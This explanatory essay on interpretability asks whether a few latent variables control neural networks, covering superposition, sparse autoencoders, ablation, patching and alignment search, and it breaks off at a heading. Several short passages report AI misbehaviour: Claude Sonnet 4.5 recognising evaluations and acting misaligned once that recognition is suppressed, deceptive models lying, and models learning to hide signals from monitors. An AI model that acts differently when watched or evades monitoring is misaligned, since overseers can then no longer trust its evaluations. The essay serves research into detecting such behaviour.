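# Do a Few Latent Variables Control What a Neural Network Does?

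## What would it mean for a few latent variables to control a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters (billions in a large language model) until the outputs are good enough. Nobody decides how the network should get from input to output, and inspecting the parameters reveals little about how it does so. Interpretability is the study of how networks turn inputs into outputs.

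One hope in that field is that the in-between part is simpler than it looks. A network may compute millions of numbers on the way to an answer, yet its behaviour might depend on a handful of meaningful quantities, such as whether the text is in Spanish or whether a request is harmful. Someone who found those quantities could use them to predict what the network will do, and could change them to alter what it does. These quantities are latent variables, meaning that the network computes them internally and they are neither its input nor its output. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a list of zeros and ones that has an entry for everything an image might contain, where changing entry 42 from 0 to 1 puts an elephant in the scene. That variable describes the scene itself, while the hope is about the network's internal version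 of it.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares finding that version to reverse-engineering a compiled program, whose memory is a long row of unlabeled bytes. The engineer has to work out which bytes belong together as one variable, and then what the variable stands for.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers the network computes there for a given input. Researchers treat this list as a vector, which marks a point in a space with one dimension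 for each number.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are ordinary blocks of neurons, work on each position separately. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a plain sum:

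h(L) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) encodes the token itself and h(L) is the residual stream after layer L. A fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the last vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Two networks with the same output

The obvious place to look for a variable is a single neuron. A small invented example shows how that can go wrong.

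Networks A and B each have 100 hidden units and output one number, the answer s. Their outputs always match, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart, but they represent s differently. In network A, unit 1 holds s, the other 99 hold zero, and the output copies unit 1. In network B, every unit holds s/100 and the output is their sum. If s is 50, A's hidden vector is (50, 0, 0, …, 0) and B's is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …, 0.5).

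Ablation means removing part of a network to see what the network loses. Suppose we ablate units one at a time by setting each to zero. Ablating unit 1 in A destroys the answer, and ablating any other unit has no effect. In B, ablating any one unit lowers the output from 50 to 49.5, a change of 1%. A researcher who ranked units by the damage their ablation causes would find one all-important unit in A and might well conclude that B has no important part.

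But B does have one, the direction that points equally along all 100 units. A direction is a vector of length 1, so each entry of this one is 0.1. The projection of an activation onto a direction is the number we get by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Here it is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5, and it is always a tenth of B's output. Removing that component means subtracting 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 from every unit, which sets every unit, and so the output, to zero. This one direction carries all of B's output, just as unit 1 carries all of A's. Removing a randomly chosen direction also has the same effect in both networks, reducing the output by about 1% on average, so A and B are the same when compared by direction.

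The example is one case of a general fact described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Applying an invertible linear transformation to a set of vectors, and its inverse to the weights that follow, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes all the individual coordinates different. A space that allows this has no privileged basis, meaning its axes are no more special than any other directions. The residual stream is roughly such a space. Inside an MLP, the axes do matter because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and properties of the input sometimes line up with single neurons there.

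Information spread over many neurons can therefore still lie along one direction. But if it is spread over many directions, no single projection is enough to read it. Olah interprets the old phrase "distributed representation" in light of this distinction. In his reading, a word's number, gender and size may each involve every neuron, but each has its own direction, and one could rotate the space so that each had its own axis.

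### Features, and how many of them fit

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents as a unit. This definition has never been quite satisfactory, because if any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah wants a definition that treats the car detector as a real latent variable and the mixture as arbitrary, but researchers haven't fully agreed on how to make that distinction.

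Most researchers work with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction, that the projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that concepts combine by addition. The famous early example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Klindt and colleagues found that adding an image network's vectors for an elephant and a pink ball gives a vector close to the one for a picture of both. Photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result.

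Researchers haven't settled how much of a network works this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For instance, the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week around a circle, so identifying the day takes two projections. The weak version is almost too easy to satisfy, because a single good direction is enough.

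Failing to find a variable doesn't show that a network lacks it, because the researcher may be looking for the wrong description of it. The same survey gives an example from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When they tried to read off linearly whether a square held a black or a white stone, accuracy was only 62–75%, but it reached 99% when they instead read off whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

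A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, which seems few for everything a language model has to represent. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. If two directions overlap by 0.1, a feature present at strength 1 along one produces a false reading of 0.1 along the other. This error is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

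Elhage and colleagues showed this in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When most features were absent most of the time, it represented more than two. These features interfered with each other, but a ReLU filtered out the small false readings. The idea that large language models do the same is widely held but still a hypothesis.

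If they do, researchers have to separate the overlapping directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features in use, so it learns to rebuild the activation from few features. The reconstruction loses information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Success with an SAE also doesn't prove superposition, because Barez and colleagues note that such methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

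### What makes a variable pivotal

A direction may represent something and still make no difference to what the network does. The Jacobian is the standard way to write down the difference it makes. It is a matrix with a row for each output score and a column for each entry of the activation, and each number in it gives the rate at which that score changes as that entry changes. In the notation of Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, adding a small vector v to an activation changes the scores z by approximately

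Δz ≈ J v

The approximation is first-order, so it is good for small pushes and gets worse as they grow. J also differs from one activation to the next, so it describes the network's response at only one point.

We call a latent variable pivotal if changing it has a strong effect on the network's behaviour, the effect is predictable across many inputs, and the variable is upstream of the output. Each condition excludes some variables that meet the other two.

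Strength excludes variables that are present in the activations but have little effect on what the network does. Shafran and Geva trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept off the activations, for 50 concepts in four language models. They then trained the probes again, restricting each probe's direction to those that the later layers respond to most. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But when they added the restricted directions to the activations to push the text towards the concept, a score combining concept and fluency was higher than with the ordinary probes' directions, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model. A classifier could therefore read a good part of what the ordinary probes had found, but the network made little use of it.

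Predictability is harder to achieve. In one example, Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and pushed along a direction for green at different positions, estimating the effect on the probability that the next word would be "green". The last position was more than three times as sensitive to pushes in general as the earlier ones. Yet this push had 3.2 times as much effect at the word "green", seven positions back, as at the last position, because the direction lined up far better there with what would promote that word. In other contexts a direction pointed the wrong way, so pushing along it suppressed its own concept. A variable like this may explain a particular output very well, but nobody could use it to adjust the model's behavior predictably across contexts.

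Without the third requirement, that the variable be upstream of the output, the question would be trivial. To get the score of the word "dog", the last layer multiplies the final activation entry by entry with the row for "dog" in the unembedding matrix and adds up the results (again leaving aside some rescaling). Pushing the activation along that row therefore raises the score of "dog" strongly on every input, even in a model with random parameters. So the score of the predicted word is always "pivotal", but it doesn't explain how the network came to predict that word. Network B's summing direction has the same defect, because the output is computed directly from it. The two toy networks show where a variable can be hidden, but they aren't evidence that real networks have pivotal ones.

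In real models, the last layers seem to be mostly about the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a readout, built from Jacobians averaged over many prompts, that lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. In one experiment, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the readout gave "orange" and sometimes "lemon" at middle layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also separates a part of the residual stream close to the prediction from the rest, and finds that it has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with a one-token answer. Finding only a few variables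 there would be uninteresting, because that part is mostly about the next word.

Going back a few layers does not fully solve the problem, since a score for the next word may start to form early. It is more informative to check whether the variable promotes different words in different contexts. A variable for "the text is in Spanish" should favour "perro" after one prompt and "gracias" after another, whereas a score for "perro" favours only that word.

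### Few for an input, for a behaviour, or for the whole network

"A few variables control the network" can mean three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another. It can mean that few variables matter on any one input, that the same few variables matter on all inputs relevant to one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, or that a single small set controls everything the network does. The third claim implies the first two, but neither of them implies the third.

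The per-input claim could hold in a network with an enormous number of variables, as long as each input used a different few. The directions in *Verbalizable Representations* come close to this. Only about 25 are meaningfully active at a time, but there is one for each token in the vocabulary, which is more than the number of dimensions in the residual stream. This kind of sparsity helps a researcher explain a particular answer afterward, but it doesn't provide a short list of variables to monitor.

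Work on circuits makes a similar distinction. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for some of its behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a capability, which researchers judge on a whole dataset, from circuits for a single query. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares the two on GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections in this analysis, using a task where the model must work out who received something. For example, it should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Limited to 1,000 connections, one circuit for the task recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits fitted to single sentences by the same kind of method recovered less than half on average.

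A single sentence cannot need a larger circuit than the whole task, because the shared circuit is available for every sentence too. It appears to need one because the search picks out important connections using scores that are noisy on one input. Averaging the scores over a dataset removes much of the noise.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) questions the assumption that each task has one stable circuit. Different prompts or extraction settings can yield structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. Earlier work had found that a published circuit for the Mary-and-John task fails on some ordinary inputs. So a small circuit that works on the researcher's examples may be one of several, or may cover only part of the behaviour.

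Averages can mislead in the other direction when the subject is the whole network. Suppose a network has 100 hidden directions, each of which alone settles the output on its own type of input. Only one direction matters on any single input, so the average count is also 1. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) instead averages the squared Jacobian (its transpose times itself) over inputs first, then counts how many directions share the resulting sensitivity. If the 100 types are equally common and the effects equally large, this count is 100. It can describe one behaviour or the whole network, depending on which inputs are averaged.

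If one type instead makes up 99% of the inputs and the other 99 types share the remaining 1%, the same formula gives about 1.1. The network hasn't changed, and each of the 100 directions still completely controls its own type of input, but the rare ones now add almost nothing to the count. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raises a related worry in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. He suggests that one might destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its predictions all that much, because the remaining 5% could be enough to get many of the most common tokens roughly right. This is a conjecture, and nobody has a list of GPT-4's circuits to test it with. But if it is close to true, a small set of variables could reproduce nearly all of a model's ordinary text and still miss the rare behaviour that a safety researcher most wants to find.

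## Why do some researchers expect such variables, and why do others doubt it?

### What people want the variables for

Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program and argues that nobody can understand a network without finding its variables. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, so nobody can test them all. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but programmers can read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does with any input. To understand a line such as y = x + 5, though, they need to know what x and y stand for. Similarly, each parameter in a network specifies only how an earlier number affects a later one, so researchers can't understand the parameter without knowing what those numbers represent. Olah concludes that researchers have to break activations into pieces that a person can understand separately.

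Researchers need such pieces, but networks may not have them. The argument also doesn't require that there be only a few. Olah has something like an operating system in mind, and he expects interpretability to be "at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated computer program".

Researchers who hope for a short list of variables mostly want to check or change one thing about a model. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) look for properties such as honesty directly in the activations, without first working out which neurons or circuits compute them. They give a model texts that contain different amounts of a concept, ask it how much each text contains, record the activations and fit a linear model to them. This yields a direction for the concept, which they can use to monitor the model or change its behaviour. Using this general approach to increase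 honesty, they raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. The approach depends on a concept having much the same direction across different kinds of text.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a broader check, which he calls an "MRI for AI" in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). This scan would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor does before and after treatment. Asking the model is unreliable because a deceptive model could lie. Amodei bet that interpretability would get this far within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

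He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. His scan would work if a tendency to lie left a recognisable trace among these concepts, including in situations the developers never tried.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the most ambitious proposal, which he calls retargeting the search, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He assumes that a capable model will contain a general-purpose search process, a part that accepts a goal and returns a plan, as a route planner accepts any destination. He also assumes the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly that the world lends itself to certain concepts, so that a model will arrive at something close to a human concept such as "what the user intends". Researchers would find that concept and the search process, then make the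 concept the goal of the search.

A goal slot like this would be about as pivotal as a variable can be, since changing it would redirect all the model's planning. It would also remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended. The developers would still have to choose a good goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the scheme robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

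In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one reader objected that the best search programs are hard to retarget. The chess program Stockfish searches through possible moves, but it relies on specialised rules of thumb about which moves are likely to win. If it were told to get as many pawns as possible instead, those rules would no longer help. The goal would be easy to change, but the program's skill would depend on everything it had tuned to the old one. In an earlier exchange, Wentworth had argued that many rules of thumb depend on the surroundings and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. Another reply accepted that specialised systems may be better at their own tasks, but pointed out that general ones pose most of the danger.

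### Why training might favour shared variables

One argument for expecting such variables is that a shared code reduces how much a network has to learn. Suppose ten early steps in a network can each identify which country a text is about, and ten later steps use that information. If every pair of steps has its own code, the network has to learn 100 translations. With one shared code, it has to learn only 20, ten for writing the country and ten for reading it. A transformer's residual stream is well suited to a shared code because all the layers share the stream. The word-related directions in *Verbalizable Representations* are one candidate for such a code.

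The benefit of a common code depends on how many later steps use the result. If only one does, a code specific to that step works just as well. A common code can also include a very large number of variables, so this argument supports variables with wide effects more than it supports a small number of them.

A second argument is that training is more likely to find shared mechanisms because they are compact. One mechanism that serves many tasks needs fewer parameters than a separate mechanism for each. The remaining parameters can then take many different values without harming the outputs, so more settings of the whole network contain the shared mechanism than contain the separate ones.

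*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests a related idea on artificial data. Five independent dials with three positions each have 3⁵ = 243 joint positions. A full table of their probabilities takes 242 numbers, since the last one follows from the rest. A separate table for each dial takes only two numbers, or 10 in all. The researchers trained transformers on sequences whose hidden structure could similarly be represented jointly in 242 dimensions or in factored form in 10, and the transformers learned the factored form. This is direct evidence that training can lead to the smaller representation when the data come from independent parts. It's less clear how much of ordinary text comes from independent parts.

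The third argument is about the world that networks learn to predict. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) uses the example of gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so detailed information about them soon becomes useless for prediction, and only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help. This is true for any observer, so any network that learns to predict gases would benefit from tracking the same three quantities.

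Not everything has such a summary. One reader of *The Plan* gave the example of methanol, which freezes at −98°C. A computer can calculate this by simulating the molecules, but nobody has a simple explanation of why it isn't −96°C. Another reader suspected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, and so may be less natural for an AI. That would be a problem for Wentworth, because the goals people most want to give an AI may involve concepts like these. He also says that researchers don't yet know how networks represent the structure of the world. The gas example is a reason to expect a network to represent energy somewhere, but not necessarily along one direction.

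There is some evidence that different models represent concepts in similar ways. *Beyond Language* (2026) extracts, from several language models, a subspace that is meant to represent a concept the same way whatever format it appears in. Across 324 inputs, the correlation between subspaces was above 0.79 for GPT-2 and Llama, which have different architectures and training data, and above 0.90 for two Qwen models. This measure is generous because it allows one model's subspace to be rotated and stretched to match the other's, and the test covered only 18 concepts. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models use what they represent.

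### Why training might leave a mess

Training scores a network on its outputs, so two networks with equally good outputs get the same score, even if one is messier inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how different the insides can be. It compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull by taking each pixel's position and returning its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned to copy the skull through gradient descent, the usual training method.

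Because a pixel's position is the only input, the researchers could draw each neuron's behaviour as a picture too. The Picbreeder network's neurons broke the skull down fairly cleanly into parts. The other network split single concepts into several disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. When the researchers varied individual weights, networks of the cleaner kind were far better at changing one underlying feature of a picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disorganised in the same way. Such a model might do arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, so it would have no single "arithmetic" variable.

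These tiny networks each learned only one picture, so the results may not apply to language models. The evidence also comes from pictures of single neurons, which can look disordered even when the network has a tidy direction, as in network B. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up, still describes this kind of disorder as hard to study, partly because it doesn't show up in a network's training error.

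Training may be unable to reach a shared mechanism even if it would be the most compact solution. Gradient descent takes small steps, and each one usually has to improve the outputs a little. A commenter on *The Plan* roughly estimated that if a mechanism has 1,000 parts and does nothing useful until all of them are in place, finding it takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps, where c is a constant. If training can build it from useful chunks of at most 50 parts, it takes only about e^(50c) steps. The commenter hadn't worked this out in detail or tested it. But if the estimate is roughly right, networks will mostly contain things they could learn bit by bit, and special cases are easy to learn that way.

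A network can compute the same thing in two places without harming its outputs, so there is little pressure to remove the second copy. Zou and colleagues note that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, and they take this as evidence against explaining networks purely in terms of circuits. It is also a problem for anyone looking for a single pivotal variable, because other parts of the network may supply the same information. When features are sparse, a network can also represent more of them than it has dimensions with little interference, which is called superposition.

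Whether to expect such variables therefore depends largely on how much spare capacity a network has. Training should remove copies and special cases when there is none, but they can remain when there is some.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the special cases exist because the tasks require them. They doubt that anyone could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose parameters take up terabytes, in a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, that would suggest a far smaller model would have been enough. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if a simple rule explained how a network recognises a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". A short explanation would capture the main patterns but miss the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

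This argues strongly against a few variables controlling the whole network, but much less strongly against a few variables controlling one behaviour. A model may need a great many parameters to store facts about chemistry, yet one number could still determine whether it answers a chemistry question.

### Should researchers still try to understand everything?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that the field has a poor record, and they call its returns "roughly nonexistent". To cling to this kind of research, they write, is "to want deep learning systems to be something different from what they are". In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different ones when researchers switched datasets. DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the group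 did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. They reject the attempt to explain a model circuit by circuit, but they also hope that some important behaviours correspond to directions that people can read and adjust.

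In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts says he thinks it is unfair to call this research useless. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention modules that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. His examples show that looking inside networks can help engineers improve them, but not that anyone can yet check a model's aims.

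Google DeepMind's interpretability team also changed course. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it has stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems where it can measure success and tries the simplest methods first. It thinks some researchers could reasonably keep pursuing the older goal, but it has found progress disappointing. For example, SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away.

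The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. So one direction was useful even though nobody understood much of the model. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour rather than revealed it. The team doesn't think this happened.

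The team says in a footnote that part of a network is orderly enough to understand and accounts for the main features of the network's behavior. But it thinks good performance also depends on a great many "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics", most of which it is willing to leave unexplained.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for trying to understand models fully. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares fixing a model without understanding it to "toggling vaguely relevant sounding config options until it works again". Such a fix may fail without warning on a future model. Gao also thinks full understanding has become more realistic. The circuit published in 2022 for the Mary-and-John task contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half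 a dozen channels and neurons.

However, Gao's team got these results by training new models to have sparse connections. The results show that a network can do such tasks with few parts, not that ordinary networks do. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models, but he also admits that every method currently scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

One reader replied that full understanding is out of reach because no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that changes the answer. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that partial methods tend to become less reliable with use. If developers reward a model for producing a reassuring signal, they also encourage it to hide whatever would make the signal less reassuring.

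Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that if developers penalise a model in training for using a certain direction, but the concept behind it still helps with the task, training can move the concept to another direction. It also describes how researchers tried to make Anthropic's Mythos model less reckless by blocking features for "security risk" and "unsafe code". The model became more aggressive, because it had been using those features to recognise what it shouldn't do. The features affected behaviour, but blocking them didn't have the effect their names suggested.

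### What each side expects an experiment to show

Lee and colleagues point out that the question of whether networks represent things linearly is too vague to test. A testable claim has to name a particular feature and specify whether it is merely readable from the activations or whether later computation uses it. The disagreements above are mostly about use, so settling them requires changing something inside a network and observing the effect.

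According to Amodei, when Claude is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", "Dallas" triggers a feature for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppose researchers replace the Texas feature with one for California. If later steps share one variable for the state, the answer should become Sacramento, and the same replacement should also work when the question is about the state's governor or is in French. If the network has separate mechanisms for different uses, it may name California's capital but still name Texas's governor. If those mechanisms are also entangled, as Kumar and colleagues suspect, answers unrelated to the state may change too.

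Ablation should also distinguish the two views. Removing a shared variable should damage everything that relies on it, whereas removing one of several copies should have little effect.

Researchers can also count how many directions they need to reproduce a behaviour as they add more varied prompts. The count should soon level off if shared variables control the behaviour, but keep rising if the behaviour consists largely of special cases. DeepMind's account implies an intermediate result, in which a few directions reproduce most of the behaviour and each further improvement takes many more.

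The test of Wentworth's proposal is whether a model whose goal has been switched pursues the new goal as competently as the old one. If the Stockfish objection is right, it won't, and a chess program switched to the goal of collecting pawns would be bad at collecting them.

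## How do researchers test whether a variable is pivotal?

In each experiment, researchers run a model on an input up to some layer, replace the activation h with an altered vector h′, and let the later layers finish the computation. Then they compare the output with the model's output without the replacement. The parameters stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the altered activation. For a language model, researchers often measure the difference between two scores. In the Mary-and-John task, this is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which shrinks as the model favors the right name less strongly.

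### Ways to change an activation

Ablation removes a component, but something has to take its place. If a is the component's normal value, the common choices for the new value a′ are:

zero ablation: a′ = 0

mean ablation: a′ = the average of a over many inputs

resample ablation: a′ = the value of a on some other input

Setting a neuron to 0 can do more than remove the information it carries. If the neuron's value always lies between 7 and 9, a 0 gives the later layers a value they never received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to 8 removes the information with much less disruption. Even an average can be unnatural, since a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 never takes the value 5. Resampling at least uses a value that the neuron really takes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends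 zero ablation only when there is no contrasting input to copy from.

To ablate a direction v, researchers subtract the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h·v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) reduces the projection to zero and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part of h at right angles to v. Later layers in a transformer may add the same information back to the residual stream, so researchers often repeat the subtraction at every layer.

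Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. Projecting out v is the same operation with α = −(h·v), which varies with the input.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers save the activations from the Louvre prompt. They then run the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one component with its saved value, and measure how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry information about the landmark.

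The prompts determine which components the experiment can find. The Colosseum and Louvre prompts are both English sentences about where a landmark is, so patching between them won't reveal the components that represent the language or the type of question. Replacing the Louvre prompt with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" could reveal the ones that represent the language instead.

Researchers can also patch along one direction. If h_s is the activation from the source run, the formula is

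h′ = h + ((h_s − h)·v)v

which gives h the same projection onto v as h_s and leaves the rest alone. This is a more careful test than steering, because the new projection is one that the model produces by itself on a real input.

A swap exchanges two variables within a single activation. If v and w are directions at right angles, with projections a = h·v and b = h·w, then

h′ = h + (b − a)(v − w)

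has projection b onto v and a onto w. Suppose v stands for Spanish and w for French, and a Spanish text gives projections of 4 and 0. After the swap they are 0 and 4, so the edit removes one language and supplies the other at the same strength. It also keeps the activation's length the same. *Verbalizable Representations* uses swaps of this kind on its word-related directions.

### Where the directions come from

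The simplest way to find a direction is a difference in means. Researchers collect activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, such as prompts that tell the model to be honest and prompts that tell it to lie, and subtract one average from the other:

d = mean(h on honest prompts) − mean(h on lying prompts), v = d/‖d‖

Dividing the difference d by its length ‖d‖ gives a direction v. This direction includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the honest prompts are also more polite, v will partly represent politeness.

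A linear probe learns weights w and a number b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the probability that an input belongs to the first set, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction is w/‖w‖. Shafran and Geva's experiments suggest that the later layers may hardly use a direction even if it separates the sets well.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, describes methods that adjust a vector until adding it makes the desired answers more likely. Because researchers select the vector for its ability to steer the model, its success at steering is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

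A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. If its dictionary directions are dᵢ and their strengths are fᵢ, its training minimises

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Each dᵢ is a candidate to test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that quite different dictionaries can do equally well on this measure, so a good score doesn't show that the directions are the model's own variables. Someone still has to intervene on them.

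### Starting from a hypothesis about the algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a guess about what the network computes, written as a small program with named variables. It then searches for a part of the activation that behaves like each variable. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always leads to the same output as changing its counterpart in the network.

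*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. The network's two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28).

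If the first hidden unit holds p, copying its value from the second run into the first should change p from false to true. Since q is already true, the answer should then become "true". But the copy gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20° makes the first coordinate exactly p. Copying that coordinate instead gives (0.60, 1.28) and the answer "true".

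DAS finds such a rotation automatically. It rotates the activations from both runs, copies the chosen coordinates from the source run, and rotates the result back. Copying a single coordinate is the one-direction patch above. The program gives the correct answer after each copy, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's parameters, so that the network's output matches that answer as often as possible. The share of copies that produce the correct answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every such intervention has the same effect in the program and the network.

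Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The natural program first works out whether each pair matches. DAS found counterparts for both of these variables with 100% accuracy, whereas a direct search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best. The researchers then checked whether the variable for the first pair was just a stored copy of the first object. That interpretation was about 51% accurate, no better than chance, so the network seemed to represent whether the objects matched.

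Their test on the language model BERT had a different result. BERT had to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, again with 100% accuracy. But they could split this variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. At that point the model was storing the words side by side, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as something that doesn't break down into simpler independent parts, and by that definition the relation was not a feature there.

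A single variable can take up many dimensions. The perfect score in BERT required 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions for word implication and another 256 for whether the sentence contained a negation, although 64 dimensions each were enough for 96%. The researchers chose these sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version of the method that learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

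*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating variables on a benchmark of four tasks and five models. DAS also did best here, while SAE features did no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage in such a comparison because the researcher specifies which variable to look for and trains DAS to make the copies succeed.

### Why a variable has to pass two kinds of test

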